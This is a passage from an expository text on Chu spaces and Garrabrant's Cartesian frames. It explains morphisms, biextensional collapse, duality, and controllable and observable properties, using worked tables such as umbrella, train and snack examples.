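### Which properties morphisms preserve

Logic can give "at least as strong" a more exact meaning. In *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces*, Johan van Benthem studies tables with the values 0 and 1 and defines a class of statements called flow formulas. A basic flow formula specifies that the entry at a given row and column is 1, or that it is 0. Larger formulas combine these using "and", "or", "for some row" and "for every column", but not "for every row" or "for some column".

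Van Benthem proves that if there is a morphism from one table to another, every flow formula true of the first is also true of the second. He also proves the converse for finite tables, where it is enough to check flow formulas without free variables. The result applies to a frame once we pick a property of worlds and write 1 wherever it holds. The flow formula "Some road avoids getting stuck in every kind of weather" is true of the two-road table because of the back road, so it must stay true when the toll road opens.

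This also explains the handshake. "Some row and some column give a deal" requires a deal for only some column, so a morphism need not preserve it. Morphisms preserve what the agent can secure against every column, but they may lose an opportunity that depends on the environment's cooperation. "At least as strong" therefore poorly describes what a morphism guarantees for an agent that does well mostly by cooperating with others.

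Parente (2024), in *Properties Preserved by Classes of Chu Transforms*, studies which further properties carry over under special kinds of morphism. If every row of the second table is the image of some row of the first, the permitted phrases can also include "for every row", as van Benthem had remarked informally. A morphism is dense if every column of the second table that contains a 1 has a 1 in some row that comes from the first table. Parente's main theorem is that the first-order properties preserved by all dense morphisms are exactly those expressible as flow formulas extended with a way to say that a column contains no 1.

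The driver's morphism is not dense if 1 stands for "early". In rain, only the toll road gets the driver there early, and it does not come from the smaller table. So "in rain, no road gets the driver there early" is true of the smaller table but false of the larger one. A dense morphism to a larger set of options adds no row that achieves the goal in a situation where all the old rows fail.

### Merging duplicate rows and columns

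A Chu space is biextensional if it has no duplicate rows or columns. Merging all duplicate rows and columns of a Chu space, in either order, gives its biextensional collapse. Two Chu spaces are biextensionally equivalent if their collapses are the same up to relabelling.

For example, someone who controls both a lamp's switch and its generator has four options. One gives "lit" and three give "dark". The collapse has one row for each result, so this person's frame is equivalent to that of someone with a single reliable switch.

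Garrabrant's *Biextensional Equivalence* (2020) gives a second definition that uses only morphisms. He calls two morphisms (g₀, h₀) and (g₁, h₁) between the same tables homotopic if (g₀, h₁) is also a morphism, which happens exactly when both fill the crossword in the same way. Two tables are equivalent if there are morphisms in both directions and each round trip is homotopic to the identity, meaning that its crossword is the original table. The handshake fails this test because going from the large table to the small one and back fills all four squares with "no deal", while the original table has a deal in one corner.

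A morphism from a table to its collapse can send each row to the merged row that contains it, but it must also send each merged column back to one of the original columns. When several columns were merged, that choice is arbitrary. A commenter on Garrabrant's post raised this problem and suggested going through an intermediate table with merged rows and unmerged columns. The original table and the collapse each have a canonical morphism into this intermediate table, and neither requires a choice.

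Garrabrant merges duplicates because he wants to treat options as less real than worlds, since there are many ways to divide a situation into an agent and an environment. In his example, a person chooses whether to go for a walk and whether to think about green or red, which gives four options, and the surroundings are either safe or full of bears. If the worlds include the person's thoughts, there are eight worlds and all four rows differ. If they don't, there are four worlds, and the two rows for walking are identical, as are the two for staying at home. A modeller who cares about thoughts can include them in the worlds, so the model doesn't need a separate fact about which option the agent "really" took.

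### Coarse and fine worlds

Coarsening the entries of a frame with a function p : W → V preserves morphisms. If a · h(f) and g(a) ⋆ f are the same world in W, then p sends them to the same world in V, so (g, h) is still a morphism. Coarsening is therefore a functor, a rule that carries the objects and maps of one category to another and respects composition.

A coarser description can also shrink a table, here from four columns to two. Suppose someone chooses an apple or a biscuit as a snack. The apple may be sweet or sour, and a radio in the next room may be on or off:

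| | sweet, radio on | sweet, radio off | sour, radio on | sour, radio off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **apple** | sweet apple, music | sweet apple, silence | sour apple, music | sour apple, silence |
| **biscuit** | biscuit, music | biscuit, silence | biscuit, music | biscuit, silence |

If p drops the sound, the first two columns become the same and so do the last two. Merging them leaves this table:

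| | sweet | sour |
|---|---|---|
| **apple** | sweet apple | sour apple |
| **biscuit** | biscuit | biscuit |

Strictly speaking, p alone still leaves four columns. It is the collapse afterwards that reduces them to two.

Coarsening preserves equivalence, but frames that are equivalent at a rough level may differ at a more detailed one. For example, a second snack table without the radio would be equivalent to this one only at the rough level. Questions such as "are these the same agent?" can therefore be answered only for a given level of detail.

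### When merging loses something

Merged rows have the same world in every column, so merging them loses no distinction represented in the worlds. If two merged options differ in a way that matters, the problem is the choice of worlds or columns. For example, two keys to the same door have identical rows if both keys work in every column. The spare key matters because the first one might break, and adding a column for that case makes the rows different, so the collapse no longer merges them.

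The cost of thinking is a harder case, because people who model decisions often leave it out. In Garrabrant's *Functors and Coarse Worlds* (2020), an AI system receives a number and has to say whether it is prime. Working out the answer heats up the machine. The system can also answer without thinking, or waste energy and then give a fixed answer:

| | number is prime | number is not prime |
|---|---|---|
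| **compute, answer correctly** | right, hot | right, hot |
| **compute, answer incorrectly** | wrong, hot | wrong, hot |
| **say "prime"** | right, cool | wrong, cool |
| **say "not prime"** | wrong, cool | right, cool |
| **waste energy, say "prime"** | right, hot | wrong, hot |
| **waste energy, say "not prime"** | wrong, hot | right, hot |

The worlds also record whether the number was prime. If we ignore heat, the last two rows duplicate the two above them, so six options become four. In this smaller table, the system can combine any two options into one that follows the first when the number is prime and the second when it isn't. For instance, "say 'prime' if it is prime and 'not prime' otherwise" is the same row as "compute, answer correctly". The system can't combine the two cool answers this way in the full table, because no row is right and cool in both columns. So whether the system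 can observe that a number is prime depends on whether the description includes heat. Merging the rows would mislead someone who pays for the electricity, though it is harmless if only the answer matters.

Merging can lose more important information in tables of events. Two events that always happen at the same instant have identical rows, so merging rows turns two bells that ring together into one, which is wrong if someone wants to count bells. Merging columns removes distinctions between states with the same history, so the table no longer shows when a vending machine makes its choice, unless the entries already mark cancelled events. The equivalence that suits agents is therefore too coarse for some purposes in concurrency.

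### Exchanging rows and columns

The dual of a Chu space has the same entries with rows and columns exchanged. If (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, then (h, g) is a morphism from the dual of D to the dual of C. Its equation is the original with the two sides swapped, and its crossword is the original transposed. Taking duals reverses every morphism, and taking the dual twice gives back the original space. This symmetry makes the category of Chu spaces self-dual, so each theorem about it yields a second theorem with rows and columns exchanged.

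Sets and functions don't have this symmetry. The only function into the empty set is from the empty set itself. If the symmetry held, there would also be a set with no functions to any set but itself, and no such set exists.

A morphism from a Chu space to its own dual is a crossword whose across and down words are all columns of the original space. Pratt asked whether a table of 0s and 1s must contain every possible column if it meets three conditions: its columns include the all-0 and all-1 words, they include the diagonal of every crossword that can be filled with them, and for any two rows, some column has 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The answer is yes when there are countably many rows. *On Vaughan Pratt's crossword problem* (Bergman and Nielsen, 2015) showed that the answer is no in general, after the question had been open for about twenty years.

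### Schedules and automata

In a table of events and states, the dual exchanges the two. Take a switch that must go on before the power does:

| | neither | switch only | both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **the switch goes on** | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **the power comes on** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Comparing the rows gives the causal order, or schedule, in which the switch comes before the power. Comparing the columns gives an automaton, a machine that moves from state to state. It can go from "neither" to "switch only" because every event that has happened in the first state has also happened in the second. Swapping the rows and columns swaps these two comparisons.

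It also reverses their direction. The earlier of two events has more 1s in its row, because it has happened in more states, while the earlier of two states has fewer 1s in its column, because it records fewer events. *The duality of time and information* (Pratt, 1992) takes its title from this relationship.

The numbers of events and states can differ greatly. Ten events in a fixed order have eleven states, but ten independent events have 1,024. Pratt's point is that a schedule and an automaton are two ways to read one table, and that a programmer can use whichever is more convenient. He does not suggest that the 1,024 states are events in some other process.

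### Pratt on mind and body

Pratt's *Rational Mechanics and Natural Mathematics* (1995), written long before Cartesian frames, applied Chu spaces to a problem about the boundary between mind and body. René Descartes held that mind and body are separate substances that affect each other in human beings, and he located their point of contact in the pineal gland, near the centre of the brain. His critics asked how two such different things could interact.

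In Pratt's account, the rows are events of the body and the columns are states of the mind. An entry records whether an event has made its impression on a state, which follows the direction of time. The same entry can be read from state to event, against the direction of time, as recording whether someone in that state can infer that the event took place.

In this model, the only direct interaction is between body and mind. One bodily event precedes another if no mental state registers the second without the first. The mind can pass from one state to another if the new state still registers every event that the old one did. These are the same calculations as for schedules and automata. Pratt starts with the interaction between body and mind and derives the interactions within each from it, whereas Descartes' critics took contact between bodies for granted and puzzled over contact between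 body and mind.

As a reply to the critics, this seems incomplete because it assumes the entries they wanted explained. It also applies to everything, including Pratt's examples of newts, pet rocks and theorems. A Cartesian frame has a similar limit, because it records which world results from each pair of options but not how it does so.

The two readings differ in their rows. Pratt's rows coexist as parts of one body; two events, for example, can both happen. His columns are alternatives, only one of which holds at a time. In a Cartesian frame, the rows are alternatives too, because an agent can't take two options at once.

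Pratt also describes a game between two players, Alice and Bob, in which each sees the other's table with its sides swapped. What Bob considers his strong points look to Alice like possible weaknesses, and his options look like tricks she must guard against all at once. This is very close to the agent reading of duality, which makes sense here because Bob is also a player.

### An environment that does not choose

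Taking the dual of a Cartesian frame swaps the agent and the environment. For a lamp, the dual describes the same room from the electricity company's point of view, and the company does make decisions. For the driver, the dual is a table in which the weather is the agent, even though the weather doesn't decide anything.

Garrabrant notes this difficulty in *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, where he observes that "possible" may mean something different for rows and columns. The rows are things the agent could choose to do, while the columns may only be things that could be true for all the agent knows. Duality then swaps choice and uncertainty. If one adds probabilities, it swaps an agent that picks its option at random with an agent that is unsure which environment it faces. The arithmetic is the same, but the agent sets the probabilities in the first case and only estimates them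 in the second.

Some dual notions still make sense after this change of meaning. Merging duplicate columns and changing the level of detail make sense whether or not anyone chooses the columns. An option that guarantees a result whatever the environment does also has a useful counterpart, a column that produces a result whatever the agent does. For example, if the power supply fails, the room is dark in every row, which is worth knowing even if nobody chose the failure.

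If there is a morphism from C to D, then by duality C's environment is at least as strong as D's. If the environment is an opponent, this means the opponent can do at least as much in C as in D, and if it is the weather, it means roughly that the agent has at least as much to allow for.

Removing a column is harder to interpret. Garrabrant calls it a promise from the environment, the counterpart of the agent's commitment when it removes a row. But the student who learned about her teacher had ruled something out without receiving a promise. "Promise" fits a trading partner, but for anything without intentions, "assumption" or "information" would be more accurate. The same ambiguity affects the duals of richer notions, such as the sub-environment, which is the dual of a subagent.

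Conditional policies lose the most meaning under duality. "Take the highway if it is clear and the back road if it snows" is an ordinary row. Its dual is a column such as "rain if the driver takes the highway and snow if the driver takes the back road". An opponent who sees the driver's choice could follow such a policy, and a traffic authority could close roads in response to congestion, but the weather can't respond to the driver. The agent's ability to condition its choice on the weather therefore has only a formal dual here, and a theorem about that dual would not tell us anything about driving.

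The theory also departs from the symmetry when it goes from a rough description to a detailed one. Each rough world may correspond to several detailed worlds, and *Functors and Coarse Worlds* has the environment choose among them. Each new column is an old column together with a rule that picks one detailed world for every rough one. Coarsening the result gives back the original frame up to equivalence, but the added detail is arbitrary.

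With the lamp, "lit" has one detailed version and "dark" has three, so there are three rules, and the two columns become six. In one of these columns, the supply fails, and when the person turns the switch on, the detailed world is "switch off, supply working". The operation allows this because it doesn't use the row labels. If rows and columns were exchanged, the agent would choose the rule, so the person at the switch would choose why the lamp is dark.

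## What an agent can control and observe

A Cartesian frame has no built-in inputs or outputs. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* uses the frame's rows and columns to define a version of both, with the facts the agent can take into account as inputs and the facts it can settle as outputs.

### Ensuring, preventing and controlling

A fact here is a property of worlds, and a property is simply a subset S of W that contains the worlds where the property holds. "The agent carries an umbrella" is the set of all worlds in which it carries one. For a frame with agent options A, environment options E and entries a · e:

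- S is ensurable if some row lies entirely inside S. That is, there is an a in A such that a · e is in S for every e in E.
- S is preventable if some row lies entirely outside S. That is, there is an a in A such that a · e is not in S for any e in E.
- S is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

Ensurable properties resemble what the philosopher Richard Jeffrey called acts. *Cartesian Frames* quotes his definition of an act as a proposition "within the agent's power to make true if he pleases". But anything that follows from an ensurable property is also ensurable. An agent that can ensure that mammoths exist can ensure that mammoths or cave bears exist, because a row inside one set is also inside every set that contains that set. This doesn't hold for controllable properties, because a weaker property may be impossible to prevent, for instance if the cave bears are going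 to exist anyway.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) restates these definitions using morphisms. A bystander who has no choices but is promised that the world will be in S has a table with one row and a column for each world in S. A morphism from this table to the agent's table picks out a row of the agent's table whose entries are all in S, so such a morphism exists exactly when S is ensurable. Since morphisms compose, a morphism from C to D guarantees that D's agent can control everything C's agent can.

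An agent can also gain control by being able to choose between two situations. Suppose an organiser can call a meeting, which guarantees that it happens, or let a colleague decide. The owner of the only room can refuse to host the meeting, which rules it out, or let the same colleague decide. Neither controls whether the meeting happens, but someone who could pick either role would. Garrabrant originally claimed that such a choice never adds controllable properties, but withdrew the claim when Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample with this structure.

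### Observing as a supply of conditional policies

A property S is observable if, for every two options a₀ and a₁ in A, there is an option a in A such that for every e in E:

- if a · e is in S, then a · e = a₀ · e;
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e = a₁ · e.

So for any two options a₀ and a₁, the agent must also have an option a that amounts to "a₀ if S, otherwise a₁". The definition doesn't involve sensors or beliefs. S refers to the world that results from a, not the world that a₀ or a₁ would have produced. This matters a great deal when S is a fact that the agent decides, but makes no difference when S is a fact about the weather.

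The empty set and W are observable in every table, because a₁ satisfies the condition for the empty set and a₀ satisfies it for W. The lists below leave out these trivial cases.

### The umbrella in three versions

Garrabrant's main example is an agent that may carry an umbrella on a day that may be rainy or sunny. In the simplest version, the agent has to decide without knowing the weather:

| | rain | sun |
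|---|---|---|
| **carry** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **leave** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

The agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It can't observe rain, because that would require a row with "umbrella, rain" followed by "no umbrella, sun", and there isn't one.

Now let the agent see the weather before it decides:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **carry** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
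| **leave** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **carry only if it rains** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **carry only if it is sunny** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

Any two of these rows can be combined into a third that follows one of them in rain and the other in sun, so the agent can observe whether it is raining. The agent can now also control whether its umbrella matches the weather.

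We can treat "carry" and "leave" as the basic options and the other two as policies built from them. We can also start with "match the weather" and "mismatch the weather", in which case "carry" is the policy of matching in rain and mismatching in sun. Nothing in the table favors either description, as Garrabrant intends.

In the last version, a meteor may hit the earth before the agent is born. There is then no question of an umbrella, and every option leads to the same world:

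| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **carry** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |
| **leave** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | meteor |
| **carry only if it rains** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun | meteor |
| **carry only if it is sunny** | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | meteor |

Every row now contains the meteor world. A property that includes this world can't be prevented and a property that excludes it can't be ensured, so the agent controls nothing at all. The three versions compare as follows:

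| Version | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts blind** | umbrella; no umbrella | nothing |
| **Sees the weather** | umbrella; no umbrella; umbrella exactly when it rains; umbrella exactly when it is sunny | rain; sun |
| **Possible meteor** | nothing | rain; sun; meteor; and any two of these joined by "or" |

It seems wrong that a remote possibility should take away all of an agent's control. Garrabrant offers two ways around this. One is to count ensurable properties as outputs instead of controllable ones, since the agent can still ensure the conditional property "if there is no meteor, I have an umbrella". The other is to assume that there will be no meteor and delete that column, which restores the second table with its four controllable properties.

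Deleting columns never removes a controllable or observable property, since an option that works in every column also works in those that remain. Adding rows never removes a controllable property either, but it can make an observable property unobservable.

### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

Suppose the blind agent tries to condition on whether it is carrying an umbrella. It needs an option that does the same as a₀ ("leave") if it has an umbrella and the same as a₁ ("carry") if it doesn't. In rain, if the result includes an umbrella, the option has to match "leave", which gives no umbrella. If the result doesn't include an umbrella, the option has to match "carry", which gives one. Both cases lead to a contradiction, as with the sentence "this sentence is false".

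Adding rows cannot fix this failure, because no row could carry out the policy about the umbrella. By contrast, the blind agent failed to observe rain only because it lacked the rain policies, and adding two rows supplied them.

The general result depends on the lemma that if S is observable, every column lies either entirely inside S or entirely outside it. To prove this, suppose some column e is mixed, with a₀ · e outside S and a₁ · e inside S. Because S is observable, there is an option a that gives the same result as a₀ in every column where a's result is in S, and the same result as a₁ in every other column. If a · e is in S, then it equals a₀ · e, which is outside S. If a · e is outside S, then it equals a₁ · e, which is inside S. Both cases are impossible, so no column is mixed.

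To prove the theorem, suppose the environment has at least one option e and S is controllable. Column e contains a world inside S, in the row that ensures S, and a world outside S, in the row that prevents S. The column is therefore mixed, so by the lemma S is not observable.

The theorem holds only if the table has at least one column. In a table with rows but no columns, every statement about all columns e is true for lack of counterexamples, so every property is both controllable and observable. Garrabrant gives a second proof, which shows that these tables are the only exception.

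If a property S is both observable and ensurable, it holds in the whole table, so the agent cannot avoid it. The row that ensures S has a world from S in every column, and by the lemma each column must then lie entirely in S.

The converse of the lemma is false. In the blind agent's table, the rain column contains only rainy worlds and the sun column only sunny ones, yet rain is not observable. A property is observable only if the environment determines it and the agent can respond to it.

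### Other ways to say the same thing

Garrabrant collected eight equivalent definitions of observability for a division of the worlds into finitely many parts, such as rain and sun. Three of them are easy to follow using the umbrella tables.

One restates the definition above in terms of complete conditional policies. An assignment gives each part of the division one of the agent's options. The agent observes the division if, for every assignment, it has an option that follows it, meaning that in each part the option has the same result as the one assigned there. The agent that sees the weather has four options for each of two kinds of weather, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 assignments. One of them assigns "carry only if it is sunny" to rain and "carry" to sun. Following it gives no umbrella in rain and an umbrella in sun, which is the last row of the table. The other 15 also lead to existing rows.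 The blind agent has only 2 × 2 = 4 assignments and can follow just the two that assign the same option to both kinds of weather.

Another definition calls rain observable if splitting the table by weather and rejoining the pieces restores the original, up to duplicates. Assuming rain means keeping only the rain column. For the agent that sees the weather, two options remain once duplicate rows are merged, "carry" and "leave". Assuming sun instead also leaves two options. When these small tables are rejoined, the environment decides which of them applies, and the agent names an option for each in advance. That gives 2 × 2 = 4 rows and two columns, which is the original table, so rain is observable. The blind agent's table splits into the same two pieces, but rejoining them gives four rows instead of the original two, so rain is not observable for that agent.

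In Garrabrant's interpretation, an agent that observes whether it rains is two agents, one deciding what to do given a promise that it will rain and the other given a promise that it won't. Splitting fails for a property the agent controls, such as whether it has an umbrella. Assuming "umbrella" means keeping only the columns where the agent has an umbrella whatever it does. There are no such columns, and there are none for "no umbrella" either, so the rejoined table has no columns.

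The remaining definition moves the choice of weather from the environment to the agent and then back. For the agent that sees the weather, the first move gives eight rows, one for each pair of an umbrella policy and a kind of weather, and one column. Merging duplicate rows leaves four, one for each world. When the choice of weather returns to the environment, the agent can make its remaining choices differently for each kind of weather. It has two choices in rain and two in sun, which gives the original four rows and two columns.

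The same two steps turn the blind agent into the agent that sees the weather. They give it two conditional policies that it didn't have before, so rain was not observable to the original agent. The first step is essential because the blind agent has no influence over the weather to give up. Without that step, moving the weather to the environment would leave the agent's table unchanged.

### Powerless agents that observe everything

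Take the same four worlds and consider a bystander who decides nothing. The table has one row and four columns:

| | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | no umbrella, sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **the only option** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun | no umbrella, sun |

The bystander controls nothing, since any property it could ensure holds in every world. But all 16 subsets of W are observable. The definition requires an option that combines a₀ and a₁. The bystander has only one row, so a₀ and a₁ are both that row, and combining it with itself gives the same row.

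Exchanging rows and columns gives an agent that chooses the world by itself. It controls 14 of the 16 properties and observes only the other two, which are trivial. For example, the agent decides whether it rains but, by the definition, can't observe rain.

Garrabrant argues that the theory is about choices, and that the closest thing to an input in such a theory is a fact on which an agent can condition its choices. In this sense, a stone observes everything, because it has no choices to adjust and so meets the condition trivially. An all-powerful agent observes nothing, because it could use its control to falsify any fact on which it tried to condition. Both results would be absurd if "observe" meant going to look.

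The reply explains the definition, but it also shows how much "observable" differs from its ordinary meaning. In the meteor table, the agent counts as observing a meteor that struck before it was born. Nothing the agent does matters in that column, so it carries out every conditional policy there by default. A property can therefore be observable without the agent receiving any information. It is more useful to know that a property is not observable, because then there is some response to it that the agent cannot make.

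### One missing policy

The definition requires every conditional policy, including pointless ones. Suppose the agent that sees the weather would never carry an umbrella only in sunshine, and a modeller deletes that row:

| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| **carry** | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| **leave** | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| **carry only if it rains** | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |

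Rain is no longer observable because the agent has lost the option "do as 'leave' does in rain and as 'carry' does in sun", and one missing option of this kind is enough to rule out observability. Yet the agent still clearly responds to the weather, and it still has the only weather-dependent policy that anyone would want.

Adding options can also make an agent lose observables. If the agent that sees the weather gains a fifth row, "wear a raincoat whatever the weather", without gaining rows such as "raincoat in rain, nothing in sun", it can still do everything it could do before, but it loses its only nontrivial observables.

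Garrabrant suggests several ways to relax this strict definition. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes an agent that can distinguish two properties S and T without being able to observe either. For every pair of options a₀ and a₁, the agent must have a policy that follows a₀ in S, a₁ in T, and either one in any other world. This would suit someone who can tell a downpour from a clear sky but is unsure about drizzle. The agent that never carries an umbrella in sunshine would still not qualify, because the condition applies to every pair of options.

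*Time in Cartesian Frames* suggests requiring only some of the policies, such as those that depend continuously on what the agent observes. The motivation comes from game theory. Suppose two players choose between heads and tails, and each can respond to the other's choice. If one always matches and the other always does the opposite, no pair of choices is consistent. If they choose probabilities instead, and each player's probability varies continuously with the other's, at least one pair is always consistent, so each player could observe the other without contradiction.

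For approximate cases, Garrabrant prefers another of the equivalent definitions, which represents the agent as a team of two. One member's choices make a difference only in rain, and the other's only in sun. One can weaken this definition by allowing each member a slight effect in the wrong weather. A promise that it will rain is harder to weaken because it removes the sunny worlds altogether. The team definition seems the most promising of the suggestions for real agents, whose information is usually imperfect, but Garrabrant doesn't develop it into a measure of how well an agent observes something.

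### Observability depends on the description

The AI system that heats up when it tests whether a number is prime can observe primality only if the description leaves out heat. Similarly, suppose the umbrella agent has to look out of the window to see the weather. If the worlds include whether it looked, rain is not observable, because no option combines "carry without looking" in rain with "leave without looking" in sun. Rain becomes observable again if that detail is left out.

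*Functors and Coarse Worlds* proves that this happens in only one direction. If a property that both descriptions can express, such as rain, is observable in the detailed description, it is also observable in the rough one, because worlds that are identical in the detailed description are also identical in the rough one. The reverse can fail, as it does here. Such a property is controllable in one description exactly when it is controllable in the other, because ensuring and preventing only require worlds to be inside or outside a set and never require two worlds to be identical.

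According to Garrabrant, something inside the agent must differ depending on whether it follows a conditional policy or a fixed one. Calling a fact observable means choosing a description that leaves out this difference.

### What kind of boundary this gives

The definitions sort properties of the world by whether the agent can control or observe them. The blind agent's table has 16 properties, of which two are controllable, two are trivially observable and 12 are neither. "No umbrella, and it rains" is one of the 12. The agent can prevent it by carrying an umbrella but can't ensure it, so whether the agent gets wet depends on both the agent and the environment. When the agent sees the weather, four properties are controllable, four are observable and eight are neither.

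This sorting relies less on the agent's surface than older models do, which distinguish sensor readings from what an agent infers from them, and motor commands from their effects. In a Cartesian frame, any property built from observable properties with "and", "or" and "not" is also observable. Likewise, anything that follows from an ensurable property is ensurable. It therefore doesn't matter whether a speaker's output is the movement of the mouth or the words, as long as the movement produces the words in every column.

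That condition is demanding. If the modeller adds one column in which the microphone fails, a speaker who controls the movement of the mouth no longer controls whether the audience hears the words. Similarly, one missing row can remove observability. So the derived inputs and outputs depend less on the choice between mouth and words, but heavily on which unlikely cases and unused policies the modeller includes.

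The modeller also has to supply the table itself. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes as basic the agent's ability to choose freely among its options, the possible ways those options lead to worlds, and a rule for when two worlds count as the same. The theory does not derive these from a physical description of a person or a machine. If physical law allows a machine only one course of action, the modeller still has to decide which other courses count as its options before there is anything for it to control or observe.

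*Time in Cartesian Frames* notes a similar difficulty with the columns. The theory assumes a set of possible worlds, most of which never become real. This works for an agent's uncertainty about the weather, which could have been different, but less well for its uncertainty about whether a particular large number is prime. Arithmetic determines the answer, so only one of the two columns describes a logically possible case. Garrabrant calls extending the theory to this kind of uncertainty a major open problem.

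## Combining processes and combining agents

Five standard operations build a new Chu space from two others. Each operation has the same definition for a process's events as for an agent's options, but the result means something different in each case. For example, the operation that runs two processes side by side gives an agent a choice between two sets of options.

### Five operations

Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) be Chu spaces with entries in the same set, and let C* be the dual of C.

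| Operation | Name in linear logic | Rows | Columns | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sum**, C ⊕ D | plus | all rows of C and all rows of D | pairs (e, f) | a · e in row a; b ⋆ f in row b |
| **Product**, C & D | with | pairs (a, b) | all columns of C and all columns of D | a · e in column e; b ⋆ f in column f |
| **Tensor**, C ⊗ D | tensor | pairs (a, b) | morphisms (g, h) from C to D* | a · h(b), which equals b ⋆ g(a) |
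| **Par**, C ⅋ D | par | morphisms (g, h) from C* to D | pairs (e, f) | g(e) ⋆ f, which equals h(f) · e |
| **Internal hom**, C ⊸ D | linear implication | morphisms (g, h) from C to D | pairs (a, f) | g(a) ⋆ f, which equals a · h(f) |

If C and D have labels in common, the sum and the product treat them as separate copies.

In linear logic, a proof that uses an assumption twice must be given two copies of it. *A Linear Metalanguage for Concurrency* has a similar rule for programs, under which a process that receives another process as input can run it at most once. Pratt calls linear logic "the natural logic of Chu spaces" in *The notion of Chu space*. *Full Completeness of the Multiplicative Linear Logic of Chu Spaces* (Devarajan, Hughes and colleagues, 1999) makes part of this connection exact for Chu spaces whose tables contain only 0s and 1s. It shows that proofs in the fragment built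 from tensor, par and duality, once simplified, correspond one to one to a certain class of transformations on these spaces.

Because of duality, only the sum and the tensor need a separate interpretation. Exchanging rows and columns throughout turns the sum into the product and the tensor into par, and C ⊸ D is the dual of C ⊗ D*.

### The sum

A switch that goes on and a power supply that comes on can each be described as a process with one event. Each process has one row and two columns, 0 and 1. Their sum has both rows and a column for each pairing of a switch state with a supply state, namely "neither", "switch only", "power only" and "both". This is the table for two independent events. Pratt calls the operation concurrence. According to de Paiva and Pratt's *Preface* (2006) to a journal volume on Chu spaces, Gupta and Pratt identified concurrence with the sum in 1992.

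For agents, *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* gives the example of Rebecca, who can play chess or put her plate on the board and have lunch. To keep the tables small, suppose that she has one way of doing each, that her opponent is strong or weak, and that the soup is hot or cold. The sum of the chess table and the lunch table is:

| | strong, hot | strong, cold | weak, hot | weak, cold |
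|---|---|---|---|---|
| **play chess** | loses | loses | wins | wins |
| **have lunch** | hot soup | cold soup | hot soup | cold soup |

The arithmetic is the same as for the switch and the supply, but Rebecca doesn't do both things. She picks one row, and the other half of the column only describes what would have happened otherwise. In the event table, the column "both" has two 1s, and both are true of the process at the same moment. The readings differ because many events can happen in one run, and none of them is undone later, whereas an agent chooses exactly one option.

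Exclusive choice is built into a Cartesian frame, while for processes Pratt has to define it separately. For two processes with no events in common, his choice operation keeps both sets of rows, but each column contains a state of one process and 0s for all the events of the other. The choice between two single events a and b then has three columns, "neither", "a only" and "b only". This definition needs a value that means "not yet", which a set of worlds doesn't have, so the operation has no direct counterpart for agents.

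Concurrence is also not a sum when processes share events. Pratt gives a shared event a single row and keeps only the states that satisfy both processes' rules, so running a process alongside itself gives the same process again. By contrast, the sum of a Cartesian frame with itself has two copies of every option, and in some columns the environment responds differently to the two copies.

### Moving results between the fields

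Replacing the word "process" with "agent" in a theorem about sums usually gives the wrong translation. For example, one theorem states that a morphism from C ⊕ D to a third Chu space amounts to one morphism from C and one from D, with no condition linking them. For processes, this expresses independence, since one can map the events of each process separately. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* interprets the theorem in terms of strength, so that the agent of the sum is the weakest agent at least as strong as both C's agent and D's agent. Neither interpretation covers two agents acting together, so a result about teams has to come from the tensor instead.

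Results that depend on what 0 and 1 mean don't carry over from processes to agents. Results about running time and final states, for example, require an order from "not yet" to "has happened", and worlds have no such order.

Pratt had met a similar problem within concurrency. His mailing-list note *automata or schedules !?* (1991) lists the linear logic symbols for several programming operations. Concurrence is the sum and choice is the product if schedules are the basic objects, and the two symbols are swapped if automata are. The note is about a particular class of ordered sets, not Chu spaces, but it shows that the mathematics alone doesn't determine which operation to call "concurrence".

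The product is easier to interpret for agents than for processes. In the umbrella example, it rejoined the rain and sun tables, and the environment decides which table applies. The product isn't one of Pratt's four basic ways of combining processes, which are concurrence, choice, orthocurrence and sequence (putting one process before another).

### Trains passing through stations

Pratt calls the tensor of two processes orthocurrence. In his standard example, two trains travel in a fixed order along a line with two stations. One process consists of the two trains in order and has the states 00, 10 and 11. The other consists of the two stations in order and has the same three states. Each event of the tensor is a pair, the arrival of one train at one station, so there are four events.

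To find the states, draw a grid with a row for each train and a column for each station, and write 1 for every arrival that has happened. Each row must be 00, 10 or 11, because a train reaches the first station before the second. Each column must also be one of these, because the first train reaches every station before the second train does. Of the 16 ways to fill the grid, six satisfy both conditions:

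| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **first train, first station** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **first train, second station** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **second train, first station** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **second train, second station** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

After the first train reaches the first station, its arrival at the second station and the second train's arrival at the first can happen in either order or at the same time.

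If the trains are independent, one can overtake the other, and there are nine states. Sending each train through the stations separately and then taking the sum gives the same nine states, because the tensor distributes over the sum: (C ⊕ D) ⊗ G equals (C ⊗ G) ⊕ (D ⊗ G) up to relabelling.

Pratt also applies orthocurrence to pigeons choosing holes. If there are two pigeons and two holes, and each pigeon can enter at most one hole and each hole can take at most one pigeon, the grid has seven states. In two of them, both pigeons are in holes.

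Ordinary automata theory combines two machines by pairing their states, which gives concurrence. Orthocurrence pairs events instead. Pratt considers it just as important, but he expected it to be of limited interest to people who design systems in terms of states, because it doesn't fit naturally into their models.

### The same table for a team

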